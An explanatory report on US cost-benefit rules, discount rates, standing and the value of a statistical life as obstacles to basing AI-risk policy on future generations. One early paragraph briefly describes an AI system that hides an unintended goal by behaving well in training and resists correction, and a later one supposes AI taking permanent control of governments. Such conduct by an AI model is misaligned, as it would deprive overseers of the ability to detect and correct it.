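# Why governments rarely base AI policy on future generations: cost-benefit rules, discount rates and election cycles

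## The future-generations argument and how officials weigh a policy

The future-generations argument is a case for reducing the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) because a catastrophe would prevent future people from ever living or make their lives worse. It comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future are among the most important moral considerations today. Longtermists apply the same reasoning to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Government officials seldom use this argument. They usually rely on cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money. The politicians above them also answer to voters every few years.

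### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument runs:

1. AI could cause an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.
2. Without such a catastrophe, a very large number of people could live in the future.
3. It would be an enormous loss if those people never lived, or lived much worse lives.
4. Governments can lower the risk.
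5. So governments should pay a great deal to lower it.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls a catastrophe existential only if it destroys humanity's long-term potential. A disaster from which humanity recovers, even after many millennia, does not count, however many people it kills. As Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, this is why Ord can put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%.

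The worry about AI starts with training, where developers reward a system for the outputs they want, but the system may learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still ran to the right. A far more capable system with a goal its makers did not intend would have reason to hide that goal by behaving well in training, and to resist correction once it could.

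Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. He gets this by multiplying the chance of human-level AI by 2120 (50%) by the chance that it then ends in existential catastrophe (20%). Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, gave a figure above 10% for the period before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. These are judgements, because an event that has never happened has no observed frequency. Shulman and Thornley rely on such numbers but call the AI ones the most speculative in their chapter. They also note that researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes of wording. All three estimates are also older than the current generation of AI systems. The argument can still hold if the estimates are far off, because so many people could live in the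 future that it needs only a more than negligible probability of catastrophe.

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, observes that humanity could last some 500 million years even if it never leaves the Earth and dies out when the Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. At 100 million births a year, fewer than today, that makes 50 quadrillion people, or about six million for each person now alive. Settling other star systems would multiply that number. Tarsney considers 500 million years a conservative estimate of how long humanity could survive, but says it may be very optimistic as a prediction of how long it will.

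People disagree most about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. Shulman and Thornley reconstruct the usual reasoning as follows: future lives will be good on average and, other things being equal, a future with more good lives is better. Many people reject this. One can think it wrong to harm somebody who will exist and still believe that nobody loses anything when a person never comes into existence. It is easier to accept that worse lives for future people would be a loss, because a collapse of civilisation that left survivors would harm people who actually live, and some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about adding future people. But the enormous totals come mainly from extinction, where the argument depends on the disputed view that more good lives make a future better.

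Governments could fund research on making powerful AI systems do what people intend, research on the inner workings of neural networks, and work on norms and institutions for AI development. Tarsney examines how long the effects of such efforts would last. Suppose a policy prevents extinction this century. It adds people a million years from now only if humanity also survives everything in between. If some other disaster would probably have ended humanity by then, the policy has barely changed the odds that people will exist at that date. He models this fading influence in two ways, with mixed results. If the aim is to maximise expected value (each outcome's value weighted by its probability), the case for longtermism looks robust. But on some plausible assumptions, it holds only because of tiny chances of enormous benefits, which officials would find hard to defend in a budget request.

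If 50 quadrillion future lives are at stake, a policy that cuts the chance of losing them by one in a million saves 50 billion lives in expectation, about six times the present population of the world. Almost any sacrifice by people alive today looks small by comparison. Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government that accepted this reasoning might do: build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and cut Social Security and medical care to find the money. They argue that voters would not keep such a government in office, so a democracy cannot use the future-generations argument to guide policy. This objection is political and does not dispute the argument's premises. A philosopher who accepts those premises may conclude that voters are mistaken, but an official has to work within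 what voters will accept.

The present-lives argument for reducing AI risk counts only benefits to people alive today. Like the future-generations argument, it rests on the claims that AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments can make one less likely, but it does not depend on the size of the future or the value of creating people. A catastrophe could kill billions of people who already exist, and Shulman and Thornley think this alone justifies far more spending than governments now undertake. The argument also applies to catastrophes that humanity would recover from, because recovery would not undo those deaths. The spending it can justify is limited, though, because people will pay only so much for their own safety.

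### Cost-benefit analysis and present value

In the United States, the general instructions for this kind of analysis are in *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by OMB director Vought (2025), revoked a 2023 replacement and restored the 1992 text.

An analyst who follows the circular first works out what the policy would change, compared with not adopting it. The analyst then puts a money value on each change, based on willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Where results are uncertain, the analyst weights each possible result by its probability. The analyst then discounts later amounts to their present value, or what they are worth today, and subtracts total costs from total benefits to get the net present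 value. OMB generally prefers programmes with a positive net present value, reasoning that the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, although they do not have to pay that compensation.

The formula for present value is short:

present value = amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the social discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a government marks down later costs and benefits, and t is the number of years until the amount arrives. The White House office that reviews regulations, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), routinely does this calculation. In OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins one year after the base year counts as $187 million, which is 200 divided by 1.07. The same cost counts as $175 million if it begins after two years and $163 million if it begins after three.

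A policy that costs 100 now and brings a benefit of 150 in ten years passes a cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 3% but fails at 7%. At 3%, the benefit is worth 150 ÷ 1.03^10 today, or about 112, which is more than the cost. At 7%, it is worth 150 ÷ 1.07^10, or only about 76. The break-even rate is about 4.1%.

Both rates are in official use. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's separate guide for regulations, agencies use 3% and 7%, according to comments on a proposed revision by the American Action Forum, a think tank. OMB issued the revision, with lower rates, in 2023. The government rescinded it in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 text, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The base case under Circular A-94 is 7%. OMB also publishes much lower rates, between 1.1% and 2.0% after inflation, in *2026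 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026). Those rates are for narrower questions, such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building, and do not apply to regulations or public investment.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays for projects that limit damage from floods and other disasters, and it tests them by cost-benefit analysis. When the 1992 circular took effect again, the agency's discount rate rose from 3.1% to 7% for projects it had not yet approved, as the Association of State Floodplain Managers reported in *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*. A project with the same costs and benefits as the example above would have passed at 3.1%, with a benefit worth about 111, but would fail at 7%.

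### Three routes to an AI policy

A government can act on AI through agency regulations, statutes, or budget decisions. In the US federal system, only regulations are subject to a general cost-benefit test.

The test comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. The order, as published by ASPE, a planning office in the health department, lets an agency adopt a regulation only after "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". The agency must do a fuller analysis, with alternatives and with numbers where feasible, if the rule meets the threshold in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026): an effect on the economy of $100 million or more in a year, or material harm to such things as jobs, competition or public health. The agency sends its analysis to OIRA with the draft rule. *Congress and the Stability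 of the Cost-Benefit Analysis Consensus* (Cecot, 2020) finds that judges increasingly expect at least some assessment of a regulation's costs and benefits.

The test is softer than it may sound, because "justify" is looser than "exceed" and the order itself recognises that some benefits are hard to quantify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024), agencies do not typically decide on the analysis alone; they also weigh what the statute requires and the current administration's priorities. In November 2026 Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, two analysts at the Tax Law Center, argued for exempting tax and transfer rules from the order altogether. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) brought their article to the attention of tax lawyers.

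Congress usually faces no such test when it passes a statute. It gets a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which by law must produce one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) says the estimate covers the bill's effect on federal spending and revenue over the next 5 or 10 years, and the cost of any duties it would place on states or private companies. The estimates are advisory. CBO sometimes adds figures for later decades, but these also concern the budget. A cost estimate is not "a benefit-cost evaluation of legislation", a distinction that American Action Forum's *A CBO Cost Estimate* (2022) tests in a short quiz. For a bill that made AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, CBO would estimate what the regulator would spend and what the companies would pay to comply, but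 not the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

The legislative and regulatory routes overlap. Congress tends to pass broad laws and leave the details to agencies, as Cecot describes, so a statute that faced no cost-benefit test may need regulations that do. And when a department sends OMB an economic analysis in support of a bill or a budget request, it must follow Circular A-94, though Congress can ignore the result.

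Budget decisions get the lightest scrutiny of this kind. Appropriation bills, through which Congress funds agencies each year, do not receive a formal cost estimate, although CBO tells the committees how they would affect the budget. Individual programmes may have their own test, as FEMA's does. Public money for AI safety research comes through appropriations, including the $20 million in National Science Foundation grants that Shulman and Thornley call a promising step.

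Cost-benefit rules may explain why an agency neglects future generations when it writes a regulation, but they cannot explain why Congress does, because its members are free to vote for a bill for the sake of people who will live in ten thousand years, and to say so. Elections affect members of Congress most directly and affect agencies indirectly, through the president's priorities.

The future-generations argument faces four separate barriers. First, people who will exist only if the policy succeeds may not have standing, which means a cost-benefit analysis may not count their gains and losses at all. Second, the valuation of lives starts from what people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, and people who do not yet exist cannot pay anything. Third, discounting reduces a benefit that arrives centuries from now to a tiny fraction of its size. Fourth, elections give politicians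 a reason to favour results that voters will see soon, often before the next vote, over preventing a disaster that voters then never see.

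## Whose interests count in a government cost-benefit analysis

Before adding up costs and benefits, an analyst has to decide who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. This choice can reverse the result. Suppose a town could build a flood wall for $10 million. The wall would prevent $8 million in damage to the town and $5 million in damage to a village across the national border. It passes if everyone has standing, because the benefits total $13 million, but fails if only the country's own residents do, because the benefits are then only $8 million.

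With a policy against AI catastrophe, time raises harder questions than borders do. The people who might gain fall into three groups:

- people alive now
- people who will be born whatever the government decides
- people who will exist only if humanity avoids the catastrophe

How many people belong to each group depends on the disaster. Nearly everyone who will live behind a sea wall in 2100 would be born with or without the wall, so the wall mostly protects the second group. With an extinction risk, the second group contains only the people born between now and the catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if a policy prevented a global catastrophe in 2035 that would kill at least 5 billion people, about 80% of the American life-years it saved would go to people who were alive in 2025. Most of the rest would go to children born between 2025 and 2035. Everyone who might be born later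 if extinction were avoided belongs to the third group, including nearly all of the 50 quadrillion people in the future-generations argument.

### Pricing benefits to people who are not yet born

Analysts cannot ask people born in 2050 what they would give up for cleaner air, so they use people alive today as a proxy. They usually take what people now pay for a small cut in risk, may raise it because later generations will probably be richer, multiply it by the number of people likely to be alive, and discount the total to its present value. They have to guess tastes and incomes decades ahead to estimate how much the policy will matter to people in 2050, but it will still make the air those people breathe cleaner or dirtier.

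Willingness to pay cannot be calculated for people who will exist only if the policy works. It is the sum that would leave a person as well off with the policy, after paying, as she would have been without it. Someone who would never have existed without the policy has no level of well-being in that case for the analyst to compare against.

An analyst measures a policy's gains against the world without the policy. People who will exist only if the policy succeeds are absent from that world, so the analyst can't count their willingness to pay, even if many of them would gladly have paid for it. The analyst could still assign a monetary value to each extra life, but that value would be a moral judgement about how many people there should be, and no data on what people buy or which jobs they take could confirm it.

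Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong for cost-benefit analysis to leave out people who may never exist. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating more happy people. On this view, a loss has to be a loss to somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is the best-known difficulty for this view. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes which people exist. If a government exhausts the country's soil and leaves people poor two centuries later, none of them is worse off than they would have been, because under a different policy other people would have lived instead. Most of us still think the government did something wrong. If we are right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person, and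 the same might be true of extinction. Critics also ask why a life of unbroken misery counts against creating a person when a happy life does not count in favour.

Defenders of neutrality can say that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, but not how many of them there are. This principle counts against ruining the soil but not against extinction. Analysts do something similar when they treat "the people of 2100" as a fixed group, although the policy under review will change who belongs to it. To the objection about misery, defenders reply that a miserable child would have grounds for complaint, while a happy child who was never conceived would not. Critics find this asymmetry hard to justify, and the dispute remains open.

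Public opinion is unsettled too. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which people tended to judge it good to create happy people. In another, 23% of people thought human extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. That share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. An analyst who leaves out the third group in practice sides with Narveson, though probably without meaning to.

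### The American rules since 1981

Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, trace the US test for regulations to President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981, which directed agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs. Executive Order 12866, which replaced it in 1993 and is still in force, requires only that the benefits "justify" the costs. Some of Reagan's officials saw cost-benefit analysis as a way to fight regulation, while others, especially later in the 1980s, thought it essential to good government. The orders leave much of the method to Circular A-4.

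In the 2003 version of the circular, OMB told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). Under this rule, the main total would include only about 4% of the people a worldwide AI disaster might kill.

The 2003 circular limits standing by country but not by date of birth, so it includes Americans who are not yet born. OMB wrote that future citizens cannot take part in choices that affect them and that people today must give some consideration to their interests. It chose the 3% discount rate to reflect how consumers trade present spending against later spending, and the 7% rate to reflect the average return on private investment. If a rule had important effects across generations, an agency could add a calculation at a lower but still positive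 rate, which would give later generations somewhat more weight, but OMB did not require this. The circular's passage on future generations offers no way to value people whose existence depends on the rule itself.

President Biden's Executive Order 14094 of 2023 led to a revision of the circular, and OMB (2023) announced in November that the new version had replaced the old one. The new circular set the default discount rate at 2% and dropped the 7% rate. For distant effects the rate fell further, from 2.0% for the years up to 2079 to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Lower rates greatly increase the weight given to people born later. A benefit of $1 million that arrives in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2%, $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%.

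The revision also extended standing to noncitizens living abroad. The 2023 draft included effects on them, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that OMB kept the recommendation to take a global point of view in the final text. The Biden administration had already included harm to people in other countries in its estimate of the damage done by carbon dioxide. Shulman and Thornley observe that this changed the balance of costs and benefits for important decisions, such as those on power plant emissions. The effect could be larger for AI, because a wider scope would add billions of people now alive to the main total. But neither the wider scope nor the lower discount rate gives standing to people who would never exist.

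Stuart Shapiro argues in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that the 2023 changes generally made the analysis more favourable to regulation, and that opponents of strict regulation disliked them for that reason. Fraas and colleagues, who want cost-benefit analysis to have more influence, complain that the Biden administration changed the guidelines to support its social justice initiatives. Decisions about standing and discounting are partly decisions about how much government there should be, so it is not surprising that the next administration reversed the 2023 changes.

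### Which version applies now

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 binds agencies today. The government reinstated it in two steps, so some writers date the change to January 2025 and others to February. On January 31, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Section 6(b) directs the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the version of September 17, 2003. OMB lists a memorandum on the rescission and reinstatement, M-25-15, dated February 12, 2025. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA who had commented on the draft revision, also dates the rescission to February. Trump separately revoked the Biden order behind the revision, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

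In spring 2026, OMB's *Circulars* page on the White House website was out of date. It still showed the 2023 version of Circular A-4, with no sign that OMB had withdrawn it. It also showed the 2023 version of Circular A-94, which Vought had revoked in a signed memorandum a year earlier.

Agencies also appear to be using the 2003 version of Circular A-4. In its method for Executive Order 14192, OIRA notes that the circular requires discount rates of both 3% and 7% for cost-benefit analysis under Executive Order 12866, a requirement found in the 2003 text but not the 2023 one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also changed the discount rate its staff use to match the reinstated circular, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

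OMB withdrew the 2023 rules about six weeks after they began to apply to most final regulations, on January 1, 2025. They had applied to proposed regulations since March 1, 2024.

Under Executive Order 14192, an agency that proposes a new regulation must also identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new costs by eliminating existing costs. Fraas and colleagues argue that this effectively replaces the comparison of benefits and costs with one of costs and cost savings. An agency that wanted to regulate AI to prevent a catastrophe would have to find the ten repeals and the savings, however many lives its rule might save, unless the rule qualified for an exemption, such as the one for national security functions.

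A cost-benefit analysis can also leave out benefits to people who clearly have standing. In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines without putting a number or a money value on the health effects, because it said the estimates were too uncertain. Fraas and colleagues call this a substantial departure from 30 years of the agency's practice. The people who breathe that air are alive now and live in the United States, but their health added nothing to the monetary total.

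### Paying for moral commitments

Living people have standing, and some of them care whether humanity has a future. An analyst could count what they would pay to protect that future. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay, which they define as the most that citizens would give up to uphold their moral commitments rather than benefit themselves.

In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued that cost-benefit analysis should count citizens' moral commitments. As Shulman and Thornley summarise their argument, citizens have commitments about nature, animals, foreigners and future generations, and lose welfare when a policy compromises those commitments. Willingness to pay is the best measure of that loss, and cost-benefit analysis should include it because the analysis is meant to add up gains and losses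 in welfare.

The argument depends on whether a person's life goes worse when a commitment of theirs is compromised. If welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied, a compromised commitment is a loss in itself, because it leaves a preference unmet. If welfare depends on how life feels, the only loss is the person's distress, and somebody who never hears that the government neglected future generations feels none. Shulman and Thornley think that plausible theories of welfare give enough weight to such experiences for the argument to hold, but the loss an analyst should count could be smaller on the second view.

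The US government has already considered what people would pay to benefit others. In 2010, the Department of Justice analysed a rule on disabled access to state and local government services. It noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who do not use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each, on average, to make buildings more accessible to those who do. This was a form of break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unmeasured benefit must be for a policy to be worth its known cost. In 2012, the department went further for a rule against prison rape by estimating what Americans would pay to prevent rape, and found that the figure justified the rule.

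Both rules helped living people who already had standing. *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989) is a closer parallel to the case of future generations. The department's measure of damage to natural resources left out existence value, the value people get from knowing that a pristine wilderness exists even if they never expect to visit it. A federal appeals court struck the measure down for that omission. The court required the department to count what the wilderness was worth to people, but gave the wilderness itself no standing. Posner and Sunstein suggest that a regulation could be unlawfully "arbitrary" if the agency ignored citizens' moral commitments in its analysis. That goes well beyond the ruling, which was about assessing damage and not about whether to regulate.

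Shulman and Thornley apply the idea to what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. It would save few of the people now living, so it would do badly in an ordinary analysis. But suppose that Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for such things:

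$5 × 330 million people = $1.65 billion a year

Shulman and Thornley believe this would be enough to build extensive refuges. The $5 is an assumption, not a survey result, and the total is proportional to it, so at 50 cents per person the budget would be $165 million. Because there is no market for shares in a refuge, an analyst would have to find the true figure by asking people, who may promise more in a survey than they would accept in taxes. The surveys on extinction do not help much because they measured moral judgements rather than how much people would pay.

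This route also avoids some of the difficulty with discounting. The person whose commitment the government upholds is alive now, so an analyst can count her willingness to pay now, even if a refuge proves useful only in 300 years. But the size of the future then matters only to the extent that citizens care about it. If they would pay $5 to protect a future of either 50 quadrillion or 50 billion people, an analyst would value the two futures equally. A longtermist who thinks extinction an overwhelming loss will find $1.65 billion far too little. Shulman and Thornley accept this limit. They want longtermists to persuade the public to pay more, instead of asking officials to spend more than the public would pay. They cite environmentalism as an encouraging precedent, since it grew from a fringe movement to a major moral priority in about six decades.

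Critics object that counting altruism leads to double counting. For example, two neighbours might be considering a shared safety measure that would cost them $70 each, when each would pay only $60 for their own safety. The measure fails because its costs of $140 exceed its benefits of $120. If each neighbour cares about the other's gains a third as much as their own, each would add $20 for the other's safety. This raises the benefits to $160, and the measure seems to pass. But a neighbour who cares about the other's safety presumably cares about the other's money too. If each also counts a third of the other's $70, the costs rise to about $187 and the measure fails again. Altruism raises benefits and costs in the same proportion, so an analyst who counts it only in the benefits would approve a measure that neither neighbour thinks is worth the price.

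Shulman and Thornley accept this reasoning for benefits to other people who share the bill. But they reply that future generations will not have to pay for a refuge that we fund, so there is no matching cost to include. The reply works if today's taxpayers pay. If the government borrows the money, later taxpayers will pay some of the bill, and a citizen who cares about them should care about that too. An analyst also has to avoid counting people born later twice, once by proxy and again through the altruism of the living. This problem does not arise for people who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe, because their interests enter the analysis only through other people's concern for them.

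Posner and Sunstein point out that some people will contribute to a cause only if they know that enough others are contributing as well. A person might happily pay $5 towards a refuge as one of 330 million taxpayers but see no point in sending $5 to a charity that may never raise enough to build one. This weighs against the view that moral commitments matter but charities should look after them.

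## The value of a statistical life

Agencies already put a monetary value on safety using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a group of people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. The EPA (2016) noted that in some rules, lower risks of death account for more than 80% of the benefits it expresses in money.

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, one of them would have died. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million, to prevent that one death, so the VSL is $10 million. The size of the group cancels out, which means that one typical person's answer is enough:

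VSL = willingness to pay ÷ cut in risk = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) can wrongly suggest that someone in the group has offered $10 million or agreed to die for it. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* compares this misreading to a mugger's "Your money or your life!" In 2010 the agency proposed the term "value of mortality risk" instead, but the old name is still used. The new value would be given in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so a VSL of $10 million would be written as $10 per micro-risk.

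### Wage studies and surveys

Most estimates come from wages. Kysar (2011), in *As the VSL Turns*, describes how researchers use large data sets on jobs and their dangers, control for education, sector, region and other things that affect pay, and attribute the remaining difference in pay to risk. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death and pays $1,000 more a year than an otherwise identical job, the implied VSL is again $10 million. The method assumes that workers know the risks and have a real choice of jobs.

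Other researchers ask people what they would pay. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent. It allows such surveys only where there is no robust data on how people behave.

The EPA's figure, $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, is the mean of a statistical distribution fitted to 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991. The estimates, 21 based on wages and five on surveys, range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. The EPA (2024) acknowledges that the studies may reflect outdated preferences and that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error. More recent estimates also vary. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) cites a study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist that implies a VSL of $3 million to $4 million, and one of married couples'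 job choices that implies $9 million to $13 million.

### Official figures

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). This figure took effect on March 20, 2026. The department started at $2.5 million in 1993, according to its memorandum *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008), and now adjusts the value for prices and real incomes.

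The EPA's default value is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. In 2022 dollars, it is $10.7 million. The Department of Transportation's value for 2022 was $12.5 million, about 17% higher.

The UK Treasury uses the term "value of a prevented fatality" and refers analysts to the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* for the figure. Francis (2018), in a letter to a transport journal titled *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, put the department's value for preventing a fatal accident at £2 million. This figure is old and comes from a secondary source, but it is far below the $10.5 million that the US Department of Transportation used for the same year. The Treasury has its own figure for a year of life in full health, £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, which a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Cost Benefit Analysis*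 (HM Treasury, 2025).

People with higher incomes will pay more for safety, so the VSL differs between countries, even though US agencies use a single value for everyone in the United States. An analyst who valued the deaths in a worldwide disaster using each country's own VSL would count a death in a poor country for much less than a death in a rich one. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, advise analysts to show separately how benefits and costs are distributed across populations.

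### What the VSL can and cannot price in a catastrophe

With a VSL, an analyst can price any cut in a shared risk of death, however unlikely the disaster. Suppose a policy lowers every American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million. Across 330 million people, it prevents 330 deaths in expectation. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the benefit is about $4.7 billion. The analyst doesn't need to know who would have died. The benefit counts even though the policy will most likely save nobody, as is true of most individual seat belts. The Treasury justifies the calculation on the grounds that leaving out changes in the risk of death would treat human safety as having "zero value".

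It is less clear that a value based on pay for risky jobs suits AI risks. The EPA's guidelines list eight features that affect how people see a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, new and catastrophic. An AI disaster would differ from a fall on a building site in nearly all of them. Studies generally find that voluntariness and control affect what people will pay for safety, but the direction and size of the effect vary between studies. The EPA's scientific advisers found enough evidence to adjust the value only for income growth and for any delay before the risk decreases.

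Broughel notes in *Rethinking the Value of Life* that the VSL also starts from what current citizens would pay. It therefore leaves out people who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) also does not account for the end of a civilisation. Every death adds the same amount to the total, so a disaster that killed all eight billion people would count as about 1% worse than one that killed 99% of them and left 80 million to rebuild. An analyst could add the survivors' lost income, but the VSL itself does not include the loss of languages, institutions or accumulated knowledge.

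VSL understates harm most when nobody dies. Suppose AI systems took permanent control of governments and the economy but kept everyone alive and fed. A policy that prevented this would save no lives, so its VSL benefit would be zero. People would presumably pay a good deal to avoid living that way, but there is no labour market from which to estimate how much. The British Treasury considers effects on national security generally impossible to express in money, so officials typically judge defence proposals by cost-effectiveness, comparing the costs of different ways to reach a goal. They could treat loss of control to AI the same way, but they would still have to decide by other means how much to spend on preventing it.

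### From tiny risks to large ones

Researchers measure the VSL on risks of around 1 in 10,000, and EPA rules typically cut a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 at most. Catastrophes can involve much larger risks, up to 100% for everyone in an extinction. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade.

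Applying the VSL to larger risks quickly produces large sums. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this exceeds a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. But a year's income is the wrong limit, because the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. This reasoning does not justify applying the VSL to a 100% risk, because hardly anyone will earn $10 million in a lifetime.

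Martin and Pindyck's model makes it possible to see where the multiplication goes wrong. They set the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption, about the middle of the published estimates. Lifetime consumption in the United States was roughly $1.6 million in 2017, which gives a VSL of $11.2 million. They also assume that losing a dollar hurts more when a person has fewer dollars left. In one of their examples, a person's wellbeing is −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of its normal level. The most she would pay to remove a risk of death p then follows in four steps:

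1. At normal consumption, her wellbeing is −1.
2. For the VSL to be seven times consumption, death has to count as a fall to one-eighth of normal consumption, where her wellbeing is −8.
3. With a risk p of death, her expected wellbeing is −(1 − p) − 8p, which simplifies to −(1 + 7p).
4. If she gives up a share x of her consumption to remove the risk, her wellbeing is −1/(1 − x). The two are equal when x = 7p ÷ (1 + 7p).

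Multiplying the VSL by the risk gives 7p instead, which is too high by a factor of 1 + 7p. In dollars:

| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,120 | $1,119 |
| 1% | $112,000 | $105,000 |
| 5% | $560,000 | $415,000 |
| 10% | $1.12 million | $659,000 |
| 100% | $11.2 million | $1.4 million |

For a 1% risk, the error from using the VSL is about 7%, which is negligible compared with the disagreement about the VSL itself. For certain death, the VSL is eight times too high, though that ratio depends on the assumptions and could be larger. Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate by Hugonnier and colleagues, based on health and insurance data for about 8,000 people, that puts the VSL at $8.4 million and the value of avoiding certain death "at gunpoint" at $447,000.

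Martin and Pindyck also say that people might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, which is hard to reconcile with a VSL of seven times everything a person will ever consume. The claim makes more sense for the compensation a person would demand to accept a risk, because her wealth does not limit what somebody else might pay her. If money is of no use to her once she is dead, the person in the example above would want about $122,000 to accept a 1% risk, and no sum would be enough for a risk of 12.5% or more. Cost-benefit analysis ordinarily uses willingness to pay. But if people have a right not to be exposed to a danger that AI companies create, compensation is arguably the better measure, and the VSL is then too low for large risks.

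The VSL is also too low for a small cut in a risk that stays large. In general terms:

VSL = (wellbeing if alive − wellbeing if dead) ÷ expected wellbeing from one more dollar

Someone who will probably die soon gets little from an extra dollar, because she is unlikely to live to spend it. This makes the bottom of the fraction smaller, so the VSL rises. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. If money is worthless after death, the VSL is about 1% higher for a person who faces a 1% risk of death than for someone who faces no risk, and twice as high for a person who faces a 50% risk.

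Scaling up an ordinary VSL undervalues a small cut in a large risk and overvalues removing the risk completely. Both errors would be tiny for a policy that lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, but the multiplication becomes badly misleading when an analyst uses it to price everyone's survival. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the VSLs of all Americans add up to about $3,000 trillion, while 40 years of US GDP has a present value of about $800 trillion, so the US could not pay the first sum.

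People also can't spend the same income on averting several catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck consider a pandemic that has a 2% chance of arriving each year and kills about 4% of the population on average. They estimate that society would permanently give up about 10% of its consumption to eliminate this threat, and about 23% to eliminate the threat of severe economic contractions. But they prove that society would always give up less to avert both than the sum of the two amounts, in this case less than 31%. An analyst who separately estimated what people would pay to avert catastrophes from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, then added the results, would overstate what they would pay to avert all three.

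The estimates remain large even after these corrections. When Martin and Pindyck reduce the VSL from seven times lifetime consumption to two or three times, the United States would still pay between $0.5 trillion and $1.3 trillion a year to avoid pandemics. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion in 2018. Martin and Pindyck's figures are the most that society would pay to eliminate the threat entirely, whether or not the money could achieve that.

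### Counting years instead of lives

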